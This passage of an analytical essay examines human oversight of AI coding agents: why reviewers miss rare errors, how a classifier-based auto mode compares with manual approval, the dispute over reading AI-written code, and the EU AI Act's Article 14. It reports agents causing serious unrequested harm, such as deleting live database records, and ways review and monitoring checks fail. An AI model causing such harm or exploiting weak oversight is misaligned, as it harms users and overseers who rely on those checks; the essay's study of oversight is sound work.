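A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95% of an AI's changes are good, a perfectly careful reviewer has a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row. The second inspection would have to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, and a reviewer could avoid it by occasionally objecting to something trivial. An alarm for sudden changes in behaviour might not work either, because Yu and colleagues found in their follow-up study that approval rates rose gradually and the wording of comments gave no early warning.

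Random deep checks might make reviewers more careful because they know their work may be examined. The nearest evidence again comes from visual search. Becker and colleagues report that filming people made them better at finding targets in general but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at did not reduce those misses either. Studies of adding a second searcher have had mixed results.

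In one experiment, changing the question stopped people from missing more targets when targets were rare. Taylor and colleagues asked which item looked most like the target instead of whether a target was present. The equivalent in code review would be to ask which line is riskiest instead of whether there are any problems. But when other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed more targets when targets were rare. A reviewer might therefore pick out the faulty line and still approve it.

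### Fewer and larger decisions

Companies can also ask people to make fewer decisions so they can focus on the important ones. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, and the agent goes back to asking the user only after the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

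Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use, described earlier, also favoured the classifier. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least comparable to deleting records from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

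Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised trial. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, which could produce the whole gap. Suppose that in each mode, 10 of every 100,000 sessions cause serious harm and the safety systems flag all 10. If the systems flag a total of 159 sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and 417 in auto mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

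Users in the "manual approval" group may not have approved every action. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. A stronger study would assign users to a mode at random and count harm in all their sessions.

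Fewer interruptions can also mean more work to review later. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests, although this comparison was not randomised either. If people still review every pull request, some of the effort saved on permissions goes into reviewing the additional ones.

Reviewing plans seems a better use of people's attention than reviewing commands, since users reject plans far more often. But the participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment often missed errors in plans too. The researchers also made every draft follow its plan faithfully, but in real work an agent can carry out a sound plan badly, and someone who reviewed only the plan would not know.

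Reviewers could concentrate on the riskiest parts of a code change. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that mark how risky each part is and how confident the AI is about it. JetBrains, which makes programming software, developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more people, but this work shows only that programmers find the idea appealing. If a tool marks a faulty part as safe, reviewers will probably check it less closely than they would have without the tool.

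### The dispute over reading code

Some programmers have stopped reading AI-written code. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, writes the requirements and tries out the finished program himself, while AI models write, test and review the code. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check that the scores match the games, that no passwords leak and that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds. He also relies on automatic rules that block common AI mistakes, and on monitoring once the software is in use. His best argument is that these checks do not require trusting whoever wrote the code. He adds that human reviews mostly produced arguments about style.

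Martin accepts that this is not yet safe and that some bugs will reach users. His agents write the tests and he doesn't read those either, so a misread requirement could affect both the code and its tests. Trying the program himself is an independent check, but it reveals only bugs in the cases he thinks to try, so he would find the missing refund only if he entered a refund.

Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, goes further and tells nearly everyone to stop reading code unless a failure would endanger lives or critical infrastructure. He has models from different companies review each change and reruns every check on the final version. He discloses that he has consulted for a company whose service he uses in this process. Models from different companies share many errors, so their reviews protect less than they appear to. His exception also requires programmers who can still read difficult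 code, a skill they may lose without practice.

On the other side, Spinellis argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. Once an AI writes the code, review is their main remaining chance to gain that understanding. Someone also has to repair the software when it fails and answer for the damage. Martin concedes that review taught people how their software worked and what their colleagues were building, and says that teams now have to find another way to learn this.

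Requiring an approval doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands the change. In the LeadDev survey, most respondents said they understood the purpose of AI-written code but not every detail. Holding a reviewer responsible for a defect they had little chance of finding gives the company someone to blame without making the software safer. A team could test understanding more directly by asking the person submitting a change to explain how it works.

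A third group thinks that human review was never reliable enough. *What Is Code Review For?* argues that reviewers miss bugs they aren't looking for, and even ones they are looking for if the same ones keep appearing. Depierre estimates that, because reviewers' attention is limited, a programmer who properly reviewed everything would realistically finish fewer than 1,000 lines a day, including tests and settings. He concludes that AI assistants can't speed up programming much if people check the work as carefully as the assistants' supporters promise. Martin has responded to the same limits by no longer reading the code.

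Human review can be worth having even when it is unreliable. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of silent defects. That is too few for a company to rely on review alone, but review would still be a valuable addition if the company's tests had missed all of those defects. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many defects reviewers find that independent tests miss. A trial could settle this by giving some teams time to read the code and others the same amount of time to write tests from the requirements, then counting the defects each group misses.

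### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also names automation bias, and providers must enable the people overseeing the systems to "remain aware" of it. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

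These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On images where the AI gave wrong advice, people warned about AI errors were wrong 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who weren't warned. People without AI were wrong only 4% of the time. The warning seems to have helped more in the second phase of the experiment, when the error rates on the same kind of image were 15% with a warning and 24% without.

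Article 14 does not require companies to measure the rate at which reviewers miss errors, or set a maximum for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several fields, defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent or less severe. To meet that standard, a company would have to find out how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by planting some in the work they check.
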